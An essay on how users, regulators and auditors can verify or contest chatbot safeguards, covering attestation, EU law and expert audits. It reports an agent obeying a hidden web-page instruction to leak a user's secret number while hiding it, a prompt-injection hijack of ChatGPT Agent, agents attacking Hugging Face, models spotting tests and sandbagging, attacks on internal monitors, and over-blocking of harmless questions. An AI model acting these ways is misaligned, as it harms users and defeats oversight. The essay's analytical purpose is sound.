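Attestable audits, which Schnabl and colleagues proposed in 2025, address how well a system performs. Jin and colleagues describe them as using the same kind of hardware to prove that the model a user is talking to has passed a safety audit. The hardware shop's customer would learn how the model did on a set of dangerous questions, but not whether a filter had checked the reply on the screen.

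Such a proof could establish that OpenAI had run the tests behind published figures such as Astra's refusal rate and counted the results honestly. It could not show that OpenAI had chosen the right questions, or that a model that passes will behave well in a long conversation about something else. Jin and colleagues point out that their method lets a deployer adopt an already tested guardrail without repeating a full audit. An attestation of the guardrail's error rates could complement another showing that the guardrail was used on a particular reply.

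Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, because their validity depends on mathematics instead of a chip maker's signature. They let one party prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. In principle, a developer could publish the hash of a secret classifier and then prove, for each reply, that this classifier had approved it.

The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computation they require. The prover has to turn the model's computation into a very large system of equations and show that it has a solution, and a language model performs billions of operations for every word. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive for this purpose and present TEEs as the efficient alternative. Project VAIL is more optimistic about both technologies and notes that proving what a model did in answering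 one request takes far less computation than proving how its developer trained it. Even if zero-knowledge proofs took little computation, the same 46 unsafe items in Jin and colleagues' test would have come with proofs, because each proof would cover the classifier's computation, including its mistakes.

### A log of what leaves the service

A TEE can also hide conversations from the company that runs the chatbot. This protects users' privacy but makes it harder for the company to look for abuse or find out why something went wrong, so some information may have to leave the TEE. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called CORDE, which lets information derived from a user's messages leave the TEE only after it logs the exact content, the recipient and the stated reason. The user can read the log entry later.

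The log is useful only if the company can't secretly edit it. CORDE keeps it in a second TEE, which numbers each user's entries in sequence. When the user asks for the log, their device sends a fresh random value, and the log service signs that value together with the number of the latest entry. If the signed number is 40 and entry 17 is missing, the device reports an error. The random value prevents the company from replaying an old, shorter version. The company could try to keep two logs and show the user the cleaner one, so before sending any message, the device confirms that the chatbot writes to the same log the user will read.

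Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with a failure that the user would otherwise have missed. A test user gave an agent a secret reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it. The agent obeyed and told the user only that the café was open from 7 to 7. The user could see the outgoing request, including the secret number, in the log.

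Users rarely notice missed harms of this kind, but here the user could find one without the company's help or special access, using a log designed for the purpose. But CORDE records only what leaves the service. A reply sent only to the user does not count as a disclosure, so CORDE would not log dangerous advice about cleaning products.

Logging raised the average time per task by only 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, across 723 test tasks involving simulated apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The versions with and without logging both ran in TEEs, so this figure leaves out any delay from the TEEs themselves. The simulated apps received 13,402 requests, and each one matched a log entry. That is about 18 or 19 entries per task, more than most people would read, so users would probably need software to pick out the suspicious ones.

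CORDE also assumes that the provider wants to avoid getting caught. A provider could use a code to hide information in an innocent-looking entry, but Shiina and colleagues assume it won't, because the entry would remain in the log for others to examine.

If a chatbot company ran its abuse monitoring this way, a user could see every flag the monitor sent to the company's staff. That would make later monitoring much easier to observe, although the monitor could still have missed something if the log showed no flags.

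### What companies offer

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a related product, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It is for business customers that use OpenAI's programming interface and qualify for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's replies. Until then, OpenAI's safety systems judged each of these customers' exchanges on its own. The new system looks for patterns across related exchanges without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

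The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and the security tools that might detect it. Each looks like ordinary research, but together they may suggest an attack.

The messages stay on the customer's own servers. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity before deciding whether to act. Customers can investigate the alert in their own records and send OpenAI the conversation if they want to appeal. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual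 abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

Companies with this product can therefore see and challenge more than ordinary ChatGPT users can. They learn that a monitor flagged something and have the evidence to dispute it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including about how it would handle false positives.

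The announcement does not mention attestation or any other way for customers who receive no alerts to confirm that the monitor ran. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that the design was entirely feasible but difficult to verify.

Shiina and colleagues cite the technical white paper that OpenAI had promised for September, and date it 22 September. They write that the system limits how much each safety signal can reveal, but that the total revealed over many reviews remains an open problem. The Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that the rollout also began in September. The white paper lets outsiders criticise the design, which they could not do in August, but it is not evidence that a given customer's traffic went through the system.

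OpenAI has since begun to offer attestation, though to keep prompts private rather than to prove that a safeguard ran. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company announced on 25 November that a small group of business customers was testing a service that processes their prompts in attested hardware, so that OpenAI cannot read them. The employee leading the project called it a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone", but OpenAI has given no date for a general release.

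Anthropic, by contrast, at first required business customers to let it keep data for 30 days if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes as a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends what the automated monitoring finds straight to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff.

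People who use ChatGPT at home get none of this. The Next Web reports that Private Safety Processing does not cover the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. Private Inference is for businesses. Employees and customers of a company that has these products depend on that company to tell them what it learns.

Some consumer services do use confidential computing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run versions of it. These systems are designed to keep the company from reading what people type, and proving that they do so is a different task from proving that a filter examined the reply. Neither these services nor ChatGPT is known to let users verify that a safety filter ran, though this is not a complete survey of consumer chatbots.

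A service can be private without being safe. Phala, a smaller provider, offers an attestation report and a signed receipt for every model listed on its product page *Private Inference*, including one called "GLM 5.3 Uncensored". A customer can get excellent evidence that nobody tampered with the service and that it is running this model, which is sold for its lack of restrictions.

### Whom the user still has to trust

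Attestation replaces trust in the chatbot company with trust in several other parties. Users must first trust whoever holds the signing keys. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, this was Amazon, which rented out the server and vouched for what was running on it. CORDE ran on Microsoft's cloud, with processors from AMD and Nvidia. If a chip maker's or cloud company's signing key leaked, a dishonest operator could produce valid proofs for programs that never ran. The LessWrong essay also lists network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the things users must trust.

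A matching hash shows that a particular program is running, but someone has to read the published code to know what the program does. Shiina and colleagues expect users to review the code or rely on a trusted third party, and very few users could review it themselves.

According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenRouter disconnected three hosting companies in November after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only services based on trusted execution environments (TEEs). The breached server had been running in a developers' mode that bypassed the TEE's protection.

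That same month, an attacker broke into another TEE-based provider, NEAR AI, through flaws in the code inside the TEE. One program had an administrative function with no password, and a bug in a second program let the attacker reach that function from outside and run malicious code. The hardware worked as intended. A measurement describes the software loaded at the start, so it does not necessarily change when an attacker adds code later. Jin and colleagues had warned of flaws like this in the wrapper.

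A company called teemoon, which had voluntarily reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July, pointed out the missing password in August but missed the two faults that the attacker used. In a separate case, four volunteer reviews of the same code, including Miller's, missed a flaw that could have let an insider at the reseller Venice read users' supposedly encrypted answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers share, from 2025, and of no provider that offers rewards for finding faults in it. These cases concern privacy, but a proof that a safety filter ran would depend on the same hardware and on equally careful review of the code.

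The user also needs a trustworthy program to check the proof. If OpenAI's app showed a green tick beside each reply, the user would be trusting OpenAI to have checked the proof. An independent app avoids this, and teemoon makes one for NEAR AI's service, but most people use a chatbot through its owner's app or website.

Updates make the checking harder to sustain. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argues that attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to conversations, but lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Every change to a filter changes its hash, so the user's device needs a new value to compare it with. Shiina and colleagues suggest publishing these values in a public log, as Apple does for its private cloud. The log can assure users that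 everyone gets the same version, but someone still has to test whether the new filter catches as much as the old one.

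## The case for legal rights to an explanation, an appeal and a complaint

Supporters of legal rights would move most of the work from the user to the company. Someone who is refused a loan doesn't have to know how the bank's software works to object. They can ask for the reason, point out that the bank has confused them with someone else, and demand that somebody review the decision. On this view, chatbot users could hold a company to account in the same way if the law required it to give reasons and reconsider, and let users complain to a regulator when it did neither.

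In *The Right to Contest AI*, the American legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing when an authority decides against them. They want this right in addition to rules that make companies control risks in advance, which were the main focus of American proposals at the time.

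### What a right to contest has to contain

Kaminski and Urban distinguish a contestation rule, which fixes notices, deadlines and forms in advance, from a contestation standard, which grants the right to contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it. They also distinguish laws that give people grounds for a challenge from laws that offer only a procedure. American credit-card law provides both. A customer can dispute a charge because, for instance, the goods never arrived. The customer has 60 days to do so in writing, and the card company must normally settle the dispute within 90 days. If the law only let customers "contest" a charge, the company would largely decide what that involved.

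*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), an article by researchers in ethics, law and social science, summarises a procedure that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021. After the system makes a decision, the person learns of it and of the chance to contest it, receives an explanation, can lodge a challenge, and gets a review. If a chatbot leaves something out of an answer without saying so, this procedure can fail at the first step, because the user doesn't know there is anything to contest.

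The article also argues that when someone contests a company's decision, the company should have to show that the decision was fair. This would help chatbot users a good deal, because the company holds nearly all the evidence.

Other researchers want to build ways to contest decisions into the product. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) describes five features: built-in safeguards, controls for correcting the system, explanations, requests for human intervention, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also describes six practices, including working with the people affected during development and having third parties oversee the system throughout its life. A chatbot that blocks a request might name the rule its filter applied and offer a button that sends the exchange to a human reviewer. But an explanation that is too exact would show attackers what to change, so a developer would have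 a reason to keep it vague.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* credits this framework with looking beyond technical features but argues that research still pays too little attention to people and organisations. It treats contestation as a social practice. People need to know how to make a challenge, share some idea of what counts as a legitimate one, and have a reason to make one. Companies need staff who are willing to hear criticism, and a review button does little if nobody there has the authority to change the filter. Outsiders also need ways to monitor companies.

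The researchers base this partly on their own work in a project on AI for the German police, in which ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium. They acknowledge having few observations of how people contest AI systems already in use. Their argument is plausible, but they do not show that a better culture gets users better results. There is some evidence that people's lack of knowledge about their rights is a problem. Two years after European users gained new rights of appeal, Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and social media companies, wrote that many people were still unaware of them.

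### The right to see data and contest automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company whether it holds personal data about them, get a copy, and find out whether it uses the data for automated decisions. The company normally has a month to reply. A ChatGPT user could ask for their conversations and any flag that marks them as high risk. The right probably covers such a flag because it is information about a person, although a company may withhold details to protect trade secrets or other people.

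Article 22 covers fewer situations. It applies only to decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, this is a contestation standard because Article 22 does not specify how the review should work.

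Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made these articles more useful. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a person in Germany could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the person could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

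The same reasoning might apply to some account bans. If a classifier flags an account and a reviewer nearly always follows the flag, a user could argue that the flag was effectively the decision. The comparison isn't exact, since the court's case involved a credit score and two separate companies.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data were used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit assessor claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the relevant authority or court, which would weigh the claim against the customer's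 right to an explanation.

A banned chatbot user might learn from an explanation of this kind which messages led to the ban and whether the company would have banned the account without them. The user could then dispute the company's reading of those messages without seeing the classifier.

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains much more detailed procedures, but most of them were written for services that store or publish what users post. Its duties depend on the kind of service (Council of the European Union, 2022). All intermediary services, the broadest category, must give users a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must also give reasons for certain restrictions. An online platform, which is a hosting service that also spreads users' information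 to the public, must also provide an appeal.

Under Article 17, a hosting service must give a user reasons when it hides their content, suspends all or part of the service, or closes their account because something they provided was illegal or broke its terms. It must state the facts it relied on, the law or term at issue, any use of automated tools in the decision, and how the user can challenge it.

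Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to appeal, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the appeal, and software alone can't make it. Under Article 21, the user can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses does not have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body cannot impose a binding settlement, but the user can still go to court.

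On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the most heavily regulated tier of the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* describes it as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the six months to September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

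The designation does not settle whether ChatGPT users have the rights in Articles 17, 20 and 21. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that scholars still disagree about whether a search engine is a hosting service. The paper argues that it is, because it stores queries to improve and personalise its results. The paper describes ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform, since ChatGPT stores users' prompts and lets people offer customised versions, called GPTs, to others.

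Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission also used the word "hybrid", but the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

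The platform rules fit a GPT in OpenAI's public directory well because its maker has published something, but they fit a private conversation less well because nobody else can see it. A hardware shop's help-desk chatbot would probably fall outside the platform rules, and small businesses are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 anyway.

OpenAI already accepts some of these duties. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and says users may appeal "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but doesn't specify which ones. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that ChatGPT was subject to the general duties of platforms and search engines even before the designation.

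OpenAI's official contact point for EU users is an AI chat interface, but the company also lists a telephone number. This satisfies the ban on purely automated contact only if users can reach a person through the chat or by phone.

### Explanations and complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but it gives individuals few rights over how a chatbot behaves. Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but it gives users no right to learn why the AI refused a request. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a particular outcome.

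Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to an explanation. If an organisation uses one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act to make a decision that seriously affects someone, such as rejecting a job application, that person can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this also covers decisions in which a human took part. The list does not include general-purpose chatbots that answer questions.

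The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so people can probably make little use of it before then.

| Rule | Who can use it, and against whom | What they can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
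| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone, against a company that holds their data | A copy of the data and information about automated decisions | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person seriously affected by a solely automated decision, against the company responsible | Human review and a chance to contest the decision | Applies |
| DSA, Article 17 | A user, against a hosting service | Reasons for a restriction or ban | Applies, but its reach over private chats is unsettled |
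| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | A user or a person who reported content, against an online platform | An internal appeal and a non-binding outside decision | Applies, with the same uncertainty |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No individual claim; regulators enforce it against companies | Notice that one is talking to an AI | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone, through a complaint to a regulator about a company | Consideration of a suspected breach | Applies |
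| AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system, against the organisation using it | An explanation of the AI's role | Probably of little use until December 2027 |

### A refusal, a ban and dangerous advice

Suppose a woman in France asks a chatbot a harmless question, whether she can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding, and it refuses to answer. European law gives her very little help. One unanswered question would hardly count as a significant effect under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 17 of the DSA covers restrictions based on something the user provided, and a refusal that comes from the model's training isn't clearly a decision about her message.

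She would have a better argument if a separate classifier had blocked her message for breaking the company's terms, because that might count as suspending part of the service. OpenAI already lists warnings to users under suspension of service in its DSA reports, so it does not limit the category to closed accounts. But treating every blocked message as a suspension would require the company to send an enormous number of explanations, and a regulator might well reject that reading.

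If the chatbot refused because the company had flagged her account as high risk, she could use Article 15 to ask to see the flag. The AI Act does not make excessive caution an offence, so a complaint under Article 85 would probably fail as well.

The law gives much more help to someone who loses an account. The recruiter on OpenAI's forum, whose account OpenAI closed over candidates' résumés, could ask for a statement of reasons and an appeal under the DSA if they were in the EU. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow it to suspend or terminate accounts for violations, and they direct users to its complaint procedures. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers 2024, describes an automated system that counts violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. According to the report, people typically review the individual violations, OpenAI "generally" lets users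 appeal, and a human handles the appeal.

If the recruiter lost the appeal, they could next go to an outside dispute body, but they would first have to find one that takes such cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services that the centre covers: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. The centre accepts disputes about suspended accounts on those services, but none of the six is a chatbot.

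The recruiter might also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. OpenAI could reply that a human took part in the decision, and the question from *SCHUFA* would then be how far that reviewer had relied on the software. The recruiter would also have to show that losing the account had a significant effect, which is easier for someone who needs it for work than for a casual user.

In the last case, a chatbot tells a 15-year-old boy who wants to lose weight to stop eating for a week. The company has made no decision against the user, so there is nothing to appeal. The boy's parents can ask for his data on his behalf, but an explanation of his personal data would not show them why the safeguard failed.

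The DSA has a procedure for reporting harm that a company has missed. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The company must tell them its decision, and if the service is a platform, they can appeal a decision to leave the content up. But bad dieting advice usually isn't illegal. The advice also came from the company's own model rather than another user, so it is unclear whether the procedure applies.

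The parents could instead complain to their national regulator under Article 53 of the DSA, and from January 2027 such a complaint could help to show that OpenAI had not dealt properly with risks to minors. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A single bad answer would be weak evidence of such exploitation, though a record of similar answers to many children would be stronger.

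### Complaint duties in China and the United States

China imposes a broader duty to handle complaints. Under Article 15 of its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer such services to the public must set up an accessible channel for complaints, publish how they handle them and how long they take, and tell the person who complained the result. Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities about services that break the rules. Parents could complain about dangerous advice, because these articles are not limited to bans or to decisions about one person.

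However, the rules do not require an independent review of the company's answer. They also require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to correct models that produce illegal content, by retraining them if necessary. People can therefore use the same procedure to demand more political censorship.

American state laws on companion chatbots rely more on lawsuits and public enforcement. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and adds protections for users they know to be minors. Someone injured by a breach can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law also requires measures to detect suicidal thoughts, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Neither law gives users an internal appeal or requires the company to answer a complaint.

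The California law would help the 15-year-old's parents only if the company had broken one of the law's specific requirements, and advice to stop eating for a week might not involve suicidal thoughts. But if a family does have a claim, a court can order the company to pay or change its conduct, which a DSA dispute body cannot do.

### When the problem affects everyone

A right to contest works best when a company has decided something about one person. Kaminski and Urban's examples include university admissions and loans, where a reviewer can read the applicant's file and reverse the decision. A chatbot filter that blocks questions about medicines and breastfeeding may affect thousands of people in the same way. Giving one woman an answer would not change the filter, and changing it might let through requests it should block. A reviewer who sees only her conversation can't judge whether the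 change is worth that risk.

Reviews also cost money and intrude on privacy, because somebody has to read the conversation, which may contain medical details that the user never meant to show another person. A company could not realistically review every disputed reply as carefully as a bank can review a loan application.

Supporters answer that challenges can do more than settle individual cases. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns government AI, argues that contesting one decision can uncover errors throughout a system and save money in the long run. Finding those errors depends on someone comparing the cases. If a company handles 300 complaints about breastfeeding questions separately, it may apologise for each one without checking the filter.

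Users can already authorise an organisation to exercise their rights under the EU's DSA, including the right to challenge decisions and lodge complaints, and the GDPR has a similar provision for non-profit bodies. A patients' group could collect refusals, look for a pattern and pay for a lawyer. Alfrink also includes collective action and representation by third parties among the ways to seek human intervention.

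An organisation that represents 300 users under that rule, however, cannot contest a refusal if the users themselves have no right to. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right could let a patients' group challenge the filter itself and ask for evidence about its errors, without first proving that the filter had seriously harmed any one patient. The group would still need to know that the filter was causing the refusals.

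## The case for leaving verification to expert auditors

An auditor with the right access could find that out by sending the patients' questions to the chatbot with the filter on and again with it off. Users can't switch the filter off, and companies have good reason not to let them. Supporters of expert auditing want specialists to examine what the public can't see and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's finances.

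*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for leaving verification to expert auditors. It agrees that users need a reliable way to check whether promised safeguards exist, but argues that companies cannot provide one simply by publishing more. Much of the evidence consists of trade secrets, and some of it, such as a company's analysis of how someone might misuse its model to build a weapon, could help attackers. The evidence that companies can publish often takes an expert to interpret, and readers can't tell whether a company has left out a bad result.

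Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would probably gain work if the proposal succeeded. But the gap in access they describe is real. They write that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user at the end of 2025.

### What an audit would involve

Under the proposal, outside experts with extensive access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. It applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It leaves out companies that only build products on those systems, so an audit of OpenAI would not check the system prompt or extra filters in a hardware shop's chatbot.

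The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A company's main chatbot might pass every test while some customers use a version with weaker filters. The company might relax a filter the week after the audit. It might also protect its public service well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could copy it and run it without filters.

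Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
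| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internals; samples of test logs; incident records; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
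| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters a good deal to users. At level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for how it works. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the system they examined is the one the public uses. This would give users some of what attestation promises, but for the service as a whole rather than for each reply.

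Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues draw these rules partly from the scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which they use to show the danger of auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. They also want a public body to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones.

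### Failures that users can't look for

Some safeguards matter in very few conversations. A filter against help with biological weapons could fail completely without affecting anyone who uses the chatbot for recipes. An auditor can write hundreds of dangerous requests and see which ones get through.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a fault that users would probably have discovered only by being attacked. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on any site where they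 had logged in.

Testing a safeguard against dangerous requests means making those requests, and a user can lose their account for it. An auditor can work under an agreement with the company and with better access to the model. When METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. Comparing the two versions can show how much of a model's good behaviour comes from its safeguards.

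Expert tests carry their own risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some such tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure what the model can do.

Users cannot see other safeguards at all, such as those that protect the model from theft or monitor AI agents inside the company. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. Users could not have found these by chatting with ChatGPT.

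The case for expert auditing is strongest for weapons, hacking and internal controls. It is much weaker for over-blocking, because a beekeeper whose question about mites goes unanswered knows about the fault before any auditor does.

### Testing behaviour instead of looking inside the model

Even an auditor with full access cannot yet explain how a large model produces each answer. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reject the conclusion some people draw from this, that nobody should approve such a model for sensitive work. They accept that research on a model's internals provides useful evidence, but say this evidence should not be the deciding test.

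Konrad and colleagues mainly compare AI models to surgeons. A hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of her brain because it relies on exams, supervised practice, records of her results, and the power to stop her from practising. They also cite a clinical study in which researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it. Finding such information inside a model therefore does not show that the model will warn the patient.

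They propose to approve each use of a model separately, because a model can do well at one task and badly at a similar one. A use has to meet six conditions:

- a defined area of use
- independent checks on the outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party responsible for it
- a way for affected people to get reasons and appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing it

Each condition scores 1 if it is present and documented, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

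VC_min = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

Suppose a clinic's chatbot meets every condition except the appeal. Its average score would be 0.83, but its minimum is 0, so the clinic could not use the chatbot until it added an appeal. Passing would only allow an institution to consider approving the chatbot.

Because of this rule, the paper only partly supports leaving verification entirely to auditors. Konrad and colleagues call auditing "necessary but incomplete". New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the law gives rejected applicants no meaningful way to challenge the tool's part in the decision. Monitoring is often missing too, even in medicine. A review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 62 had documents that included plans for a forward-looking study after release.

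Behavioural tests also have a problem that exams for surgeons mostly don't, which is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test conversations from real ones, while people scored 0.92. A score of 0.5 is guesswork, and 0.83 means the model would rank a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Other researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform when prompted or trained to. Konrad and colleagues concede that looking inside the model may be the most direct way to detect such deception.

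### Evaluators inside the companies

The proposal had little effect on the largest companies until September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" followed revelations that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

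Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. They may not see customer data or legally privileged messages, and they need internal approval to see the model's design. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require it to redact passages in a few categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

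These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers, where METR is so far the only organisation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

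The terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the engagements are short and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

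ChatGPT users will learn less from this programme than they might expect from its publicity. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. These assessments may show a lot about whether the company can control its own agents, but they are not designed to measure how often ChatGPT's filters block a harmless question or miss a dangerous one.

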